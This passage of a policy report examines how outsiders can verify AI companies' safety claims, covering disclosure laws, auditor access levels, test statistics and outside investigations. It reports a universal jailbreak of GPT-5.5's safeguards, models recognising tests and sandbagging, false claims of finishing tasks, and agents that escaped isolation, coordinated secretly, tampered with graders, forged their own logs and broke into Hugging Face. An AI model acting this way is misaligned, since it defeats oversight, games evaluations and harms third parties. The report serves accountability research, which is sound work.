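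Singer and colleagues concede part of this. They write that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models, that the government must receive enough information about serious incidents, and that the state has to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely. They also say the state still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. These large questions remain open a year after the law passed. The report discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group at OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the answers.

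Eight days after the Carnegie report appeared, Newsom released recommendations that would supply much of the missing verification. The state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. He also proposed wider incident reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals, but Newsom had already signed two bills creating frameworks for independent verifiers and auditors.

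### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly survey, is the best measure of what companies publish. It gives each of 13 companies a score out of 100 based on whether the company has made specific facts public. These facts cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, its abilities, risks and release, and its use and effects afterwards. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices and add disclosures.

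The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. Some of that movement comes from changes in the survey. In 2024 companies could submit facts they had never published, and in 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

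A high score shows openness rather than safety, and many of the indicators have little to do with catastrophe. The most relevant findings concern evaluations. Companies reported many tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions may do well on them without having the general ability or caution that the test is supposed to measure.

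The index appeared a month before SB 53 took effect, so it is a baseline for judging the law. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to bring improvement on many of the subjects where they found the most secrecy. SB 53 will not help much with these either, since it does not require developers to publish their training data, their computing power or how people use their models. (A separate California law requires documentation of training data.) Because SB 53 uses computing power to decide which models it covers, this secrecy means outsiders often can't tell whether a developer that published nothing was breaking the law or was exempt from it. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether anyone but the developer can verify who is covered.

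### What a reader cannot check

To rerun a test whose published result they doubt, readers need the test questions, the version of the model that the developer tested and often a copy without trained refusals. SB 53 doesn't oblige developers to share any of these. Even an accurate test result sometimes doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's biological-risk tests of o1-preview, which relied on multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for real ability. The analyst couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could.

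Omissions are even harder to detect. Suppose that a developer's framework treats a score of 50% on some test as dangerous. The developer runs the test five times with different prompts and tools, and the model scores 22%, 25%, 31%, 38% and 61%. The developer reports an average of about 35%, well below the threshold. The average is correct, but one run exceeded the threshold, and an attacker would use the prompts and tools from that run. Anyone with the full records would see this, but a reader of the summary would have no reason to ask about individual runs. SB 53 also requires summaries only of assessments carried out under the developer's framework, so it does not clearly require the developer to report a worrying result from some other experiment.

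Readers can at least tell when a developer has redacted something. Both states let a developer remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law appoints anyone to compare the two versions. If a developer cuts a paragraph on safeguards and cites public safety, readers can't tell whether the paragraph would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. METR read the passages that Anthropic removed from its 2025 pilot risk report, but Anthropic gave it that access voluntarily.

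Publication may also come too late to be useful. SB 53 allows developers to publish the public report on the day they release a model, but if the model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, biosecurity officials need to know before then. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose new capabilities closer to the time they notice them, to give the public longer to prepare.

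### Holding a developer to its words

Defenders of disclosure can reply that a published statement is useful even if no one can check it at the time, because people can later compare it with what comes out through an accident, a lawsuit or an employee. Wildeford argues that transparency gives outsiders what they need to judge "whether companies are telling the truth" and makes it harder for companies to pretend that their models are safer than they are.

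SB 53 gives these disclosures legal force. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework, and failing to follow it is itself a violation that carries civil penalties. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and a published framework gives them specific commitments to compare with what the developer does. These rules give a safety claim some credibility, because a developer that lies takes a legal risk.

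The size of the risk depends on the chance of discovery and on an exemption in both states for statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption is fair, since without it a company could be penalized for an honest error in a fast-moving emergency, but it is also broad. OpenAI would probably be hard to prosecute over its first account of the Hugging Face breach, which it presented as provisional, even if a court held that the account concerned catastrophic risk.

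The ban on false statements also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to prove false than a promise to run a named monitor on every internal test. New York's law discourages vagueness by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail", wording that California's law lacks. New York's new office can also write rules that clarify what the phrase requires.

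## What can outsiders establish at each level of access?

A detailed claim is easier to disprove than a vague one, but only for people who can get at the evidence. At the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models could usually do little more than send them questions and read the answers, which computer scientists call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was too little. A model accepts so many inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and their choice of questions biases the result. They can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

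*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and works regardless of how the system is built. The two papers are largely compatible, since both treat queries as the minimum. How much more access an auditor needs depends on which part of a safety claim is in doubt.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts that a developer can grant in different amounts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

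### Access to the model

Anyone with an account can check how the public product answers a dangerous request today. One reproducible failure is enough to refute a claim that the safeguards always hold. Testing the public product is a poor way to check claims about capability, because refusals and filters hide what the model could do, and request limits may stop outsiders from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. The results may also go out of date quickly, because a developer can loosen a filter, add a tool or send some users to a different model without retraining anything. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift.

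Testers can check the capability claim if they have a version of the model without refusals. If they can also switch the classifiers on and off, they can try the same request with and without protections and see how much each layer contributes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) turned off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and let it use the live internet while it attacked simulated networks. The institute wanted to measure ability, but it also found 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope of the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models, according to OpenAI.

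Even without refusals, a test shows only the capabilities that the testers managed to elicit. According to OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, UK AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) in simulated networks, and its performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

The chain of thought helps testers tell whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or sandbagging. If the correct answer appears in the reasoning and a wrong one in the reply, the score is misleading. Reasoning that shows no sign of refusal or sandbagging is weaker evidence, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Access to the chain of thought still counts as black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, since the testers see only text.

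Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and, in the same scheme, the right to train it further. Testers might train the model on a few examples of a dangerous task done well. If its score then jumps, it probably already had the ability. If the score barely changes, the developer's claim about the model's limits becomes more credible. The test also shows what could happen if customers can retrain the model or a thief steals its weights. But long training may teach the model something new, so testers have to judge whether it had the ability beforehand.

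Grey-box testers may also see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Suppose a dangerous answer begins with a token that the model produces once in 10,000 times. A tester who made 100 ordinary attempts would have about a 1% chance of seeing that token, but one with log-probabilities could spot it immediately. For safeguards, the equivalent is the score that a classifier gives each request, which shows how close the request came to being blocked. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its American counterpart such scores, along with details of how the safeguards work and their known weaknesses.

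White-box access lets testers examine the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) and the gradients, which show how a small change in one part of the system would alter the output. Testers can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards an answer it would otherwise refuse, rather than guessing which wording might work. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands such attacks deserves more confidence than one that has withstood only attacks made without white-box access. Testers can also search the activations for patterns associated with lying or with hidden knowledge. They do not need a copy of the weights, since a developer can let them run any analysis they like on its own servers.

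Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model, so its value for closed models is plausible but unproven. Even complete access to the weights would not show outsiders whether the company followed its own rules.

### Access to records and people

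Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to everything around the model: training data, code, internal test results and deployment details. It is separate from access to the weights, so a developer can grant either without the other.

With access to the training data, testers can check claims about what a model should not know. They can see which dangerous subjects the developer tried to exclude, how much of that material got past its filters, and whether the data included the test questions. Access to the data can't replace access to the model. Even testers who have the entire dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, by questioning the model.

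Internal results let outsiders check whether the developer reported its tests fully, but how well they can check depends on how the developer shares the results. The weakest form is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the statement OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. This is still the developer's word, though it is specific enough for later evidence to disprove. Full transcripts are much better because they show whether a low score came from inability or from a badly run test, and whether the developer left out an alarming result.

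Configuration files and logs show where and when a safeguard ran, which is where Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were weak. To check claims about a company's conduct, auditors also need access to staff. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors read release checklists and records of decisions, then interview staff in several departments about how the company makes decisions in practice, which may differ from its written policy.

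All this takes time, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with less than three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may keep changing the model while the tests run.

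Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three access levels. The lowest gives evaluators 20 business days, a version of the model without refusals, and its chain of thought. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less time than even this level requires. The middle level also lets evaluators train the model further and gives them log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's test methods. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide this level today. The top level adds the model's internals, full internal reports and more time.

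### What a clean test proves

Suppose that testers try 300 times to make a model do something dangerous, each attempt independent of the others, and it never does. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

At any higher rate, the chance would be even smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%, but they can't say that it is zero. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular model reaches a million uses very quickly.

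Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on a model's failure rate, with 95% confidence. To show with that confidence that a model fails no more than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million clean runs. Whether such a low rate is necessary depends on the failure. A rude reply in 1% of conversations is a nuisance, but a person who wants help with a weapon can ask again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

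The calculation also favors the developer, because the runs in a real test are often not independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 prompts tried ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

A further assumption is that the test resembles real use, but some tests are deliberately harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed gory content about 29% of the time on a set of difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that the error rates on this set do not represent ordinary traffic, because it built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Difficult test sets are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but they can't show how often a failure will occur in practice.

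To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its policies, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. It predicted from the results that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy before any outside filters acted. At that rate, a test on 300 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 97% chance of finding no violations, even though a million replies would contain around 86.

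OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations and comparing the result with what had happened. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer failures. That is impressive, but the method leaves out conversations with images and users who do not allow OpenAI to train on their data. Because it replaces only the last reply, it can't show how a conversation would have developed with the new model, or what people will try once they learn it can do more. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise without access to users' conversations.

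The failure rate in ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to how often attackers will succeed, because they search for a prompt that works and then reuse it. An attack that nobody has found yet adds nothing to the measured rate, but once someone publishes it, anyone who copies it may succeed close to 100% of the time.

### The safeguards on GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI considered it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks, and it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that Anthropic was limiting its similarly capable Mythos to a small group of users. OpenAI instead offered GPT-5.5 to the public, relied on refusals,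 monitoring and account bans to prevent misuse, and gave vetted security professionals fuller access.

UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for these safeguards, meaning an attack that works on a whole class of requests. The jailbreak drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's system card discloses all of this.

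The jailbreak proved that the configuration UK AISI tested was vulnerable. For the configuration released to the public, readers had to rely on OpenAI's report of separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. This is good evidence that the company had fixed the holes those experts found, but it does not show that UK AISI's own attack had stopped working, or that another six hours of skilled effort would have failed to produce a new one.

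Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it allowed that the updated safeguards might be robust. That conclusion is a little too strong, since outside experts took part in the later tests, but OpenAI chose what to report about them. UK AISI had the skill, a cooperative developer and far better access than the public, but it did not have the correctly configured copy of the final system that it needed before the launch. Access to the weights would not have made up for that.

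### When a model recognises a test

Testers who predict a model's behaviour from a test assume that it will act the same way in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. A good result does little to distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because both can produce the same results.

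Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, encountered this difficulty with GPT-5.5. It found that 22.1% of the model's samples contained written signs of at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment test, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on a test that gives it an incentive to score below 50%, but Apollo could not tell from the score alone whether the model was honest or had recognised the test. With the incentive, 52% of samples showed awareness of a test, compared with none without it, and some contained the description "sandbagging/deception eval". These percentages count only awareness expressed in writing, so the true figures may be higher.

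A bad result still counts as evidence even if the model knew it was being tested. Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Evidence from inside a model can partly resolve doubts about whether its good behaviour in tests is genuine. Researchers can train a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations, to look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Results on open models are promising, but outsiders need grey-box or white-box access to use probes on a closed model. Further training can also bring out an ability that the model withheld in the test.

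Real work is another source of evidence, because it gives a model less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo portions of its employees' coding sessions. In most categories, OpenAI found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in earlier models, though none that it considered severe. Logs of actual use are better still because nothing in them is staged, but they can't show what a model would do with an opportunity it has not yet had. Testers can also examine protections that don't depend on the model's good intentions. For example, a model can't escape over the internet from a sandbox that has no connection to it, whether or not the model knows that someone is watching.

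### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who combines several kinds of evidence still has to tell readers how much to rely on the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this, based on what the auditor examined and what they took on trust. The levels grade confidence in a finding, good or bad, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

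**AAL-1, limited assurance**, covers one AI system and the decisions related to it. The auditors question several versions of the model, read its chain of thought, switch safety classifiers on and off, and see a small amount of internal material. They interview key staff but accept most of what the company tells them. After a few weeks, they might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between policies and documents. They would probably miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and their findings don't cover the company's other models, such as an internal research model with wider permissions than the public product.

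**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. Over several months, auditors use grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and the company's unredacted safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). They repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff across departments and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They can then say, for instance, that they reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own release procedure. An AAL-2 auditor in UK AISI's position could not have vouched for GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

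At this level, auditors should be able to expose carelessness and selective reporting, provided that the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors would have found Anthropic's switched-off filters only if their sample had included the contractors' platforms.

**AAL-3, high assurance**, covers the whole company. Auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any system or decision over several years. They also track how the company uses its computing power, because unexplained use could point to a hidden training run. They no longer assume that the company is honest, but they assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could conclude that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. They might still miss a conspiracy that had compromised the monitoring.

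**AAL-4, very high assurance**, is designed to withstand determined, well-funded cheating. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, and whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. Auditors also use tamper-evident records, cryptographic checks and hardware tests. They could judge whether a company has kept to an agreed restriction even if it tries to evade detection. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The remaining risk is an evasion technique or cryptographic flaw that nobody has yet discovered.

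| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

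Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the later dates depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The failures of 2026 support AAL-2, because an auditor who trusts a company's honesty but checks its competence could find many of the mistakes behind them. AAL-1 leaves too much of a company's competence unchecked, since its auditors can't reliably tell whether the company does what its documents describe.

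## What has happened when outsiders were let in?

In 2026 some developers gave outsiders more than a model to test. METR assessed four companies in February and March, using unreleased models and internal information. In the summer OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators.

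### Four companies and their internal agents

AI agents now do much of the engineering work inside AI companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, examines whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human knowing about it or having allowed it. Testing one model just before its release can't settle that question, because the answer also depends on how the company uses and monitors its models. METR therefore assessed whole companies, in an exercise it could repeat at intervals regardless of what they were releasing.

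Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment, whose window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Donors fund METR, which in August announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

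METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To measure the agents' means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

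METR drew its evidence on agents' motives mostly from real incidents, which it collected from system cards, the companies' private accounts and its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

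METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and an agent could disable or fool them. Separate stress tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn both found new vulnerabilities.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

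The Hugging Face break-in two months later was not a rogue deployment in this sense, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself. But it closely fits METR's finding on motive, because agents given hard tasks went far beyond their limits to pass those tasks. It also shows how much the reassuring half of the conclusion depends on the word "actively", since OpenAI's agents communicated for weeks before anyone at the company with the authority to stop them understood what was happening.

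The companies had no right to approve the public report. This improved on earlier agreements but didn't become the rule. METR and OpenAI had both worked under these terms, but in June, one month after the report came out, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

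A company could also withdraw from the risk assessment at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, even after reading METR's private report and disliking it, without the public learning that it had taken part. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. The option to withdraw gave every participant some leverage over what METR wrote, even if nobody used it.

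The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that the published version omits some interesting details that supported its main claims. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response.

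METR says it felt pressure because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise (the silent exit, for example) and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

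These pressures all favoured the companies, and METR published the alarming part of its conclusion in spite of them, so that part is easier to believe. What the report leaves out deserves more suspicion. A regulator could not learn from the public version which of the four companies monitored its agents worst.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR published a proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would mainly ask what "motives" lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had given rise to them. The following evening, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI to look into the Hugging Face attack.

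OpenAI had planned for the investigators to stay two days, but it invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data, and on 15 and 16 August to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, therefore rests on six days of work on site. METR took no payment from OpenAI, as is its standard policy for independent assessments, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

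OpenAI set the terms. The scope covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the team saw dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal inquiry and planned fixes. The team could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, but it could ask for more data. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom it describes as forthcoming.

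For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it received 1,196, this time selected by whether an agent had interacted with the main message board. The new selection method was probably as important as the larger number, because a search for signs of intrusion finds agents that attacked Hugging Face but can miss those that organised the work or developed the techniques. Until the third visit, the team had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Cotra said in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* report published in The Indian Express, that the team learned only on its last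 day how elaborately the agents had organised themselves. Had the investigation ended after two days, as planned, its account of the attack would have been wrong in important ways.

#### What the team found

In ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents were taking, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness can't be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could install software packages from a store inside OpenAI, and because the store did not keep its users apart, they noticed traces of one another there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent began leaving messages in the store's cache. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had sent more than 70,000 messages and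 files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, by swapping the target program for an easier one, altering the logs or tampering with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and about 700 agents joined it. OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so submitting a generated flag would have worked.

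OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. The outside team concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. A developer that believed the first account might guard its answer keys better, but that would have done little to stop these agents, because they already had the answers.

The agents also researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one entry showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The team found only small, obvious trials of the technique. Even so, this may be the most important finding for future audits, because an auditor's best evidence about an agent is usually the record of what it did. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that keep these records as security-critical infrastructure.

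#### How far the findings can be trusted

The team tested for itself how complete the final set of transcripts was. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that it held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check doesn't depend on the developer's word, but it works only if the record of the board is intact. OpenAI copied that record on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered anything important but can't rule it out.

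A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not read most of the evidence. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had them analysed by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one of the studied agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocuous description to a private Hugging Face repository, the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". The team did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

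The researchers checked what they could by hand, and they point out that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. More time would have allowed more checking but would not have removed the problem, which anyone who audits large numbers of AI agents will also face.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the published report paraphrases some of the others. The team also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also says the researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this influenced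 their judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

METR's team could say little about its central question, how training had produced the agents' motives. OpenAI redacted some of the context on how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but this was outside the scope of the team's work. OpenAI has said that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, but the public still has only the company's word on how, and on whether it has fixed the problem.

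Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the *New York Times* that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity and whether the company was fixing the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it learned to better support future investigations. Both assessments are reasonable, since the public learned far more about the attack from the investigation than from OpenAI's first statements, but the investigation left out questions that any full inquiry would have started with.

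### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI development. The first step in his plan was to have independent evaluators work inside AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day by promising "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

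OpenAI also said in September that a developer and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. That rule is sensible for a contractor with a defined job, but it fits poorly with Altman's promise, since employees don't usually have to negotiate what they may look at. Both companies then spent weeks discussing with evaluators who would control publication.

### METR's team at Anthropic

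Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October, in a post titled *An update on independent evaluators*. Its staff may share information with METR's six-person team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in the few categories that remain off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

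According to the part of the post that Infobae quotes, when Anthropic requires a redaction, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This partly solves a problem with redactions under California's law, where readers have no independent judgement of whether a cut was fair. In return, the team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who deal with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

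Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Its own system does not yet meet them all. It has three tiers of evaluators. METR is alone in the top tier, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, and those in the lowest tier need approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right of approval over new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. According to Reuters, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

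METR's team of six at Anthropic may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that he is right about the volume, since three researchers could not read even one week of agents' transcripts without help from AI. METR's team does have more time at the company to follow up on what it finds, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had to do this during return visits.

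### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November divide the work among four organisations. Apollo Research, which has the most detailed assignment, will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. This includes looking for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will assess how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they do not cover. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

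The terms that the companies and evaluators announced differ widely.

| Evaluator | Scope | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date reported | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | No veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories, which METR may publicly dispute |
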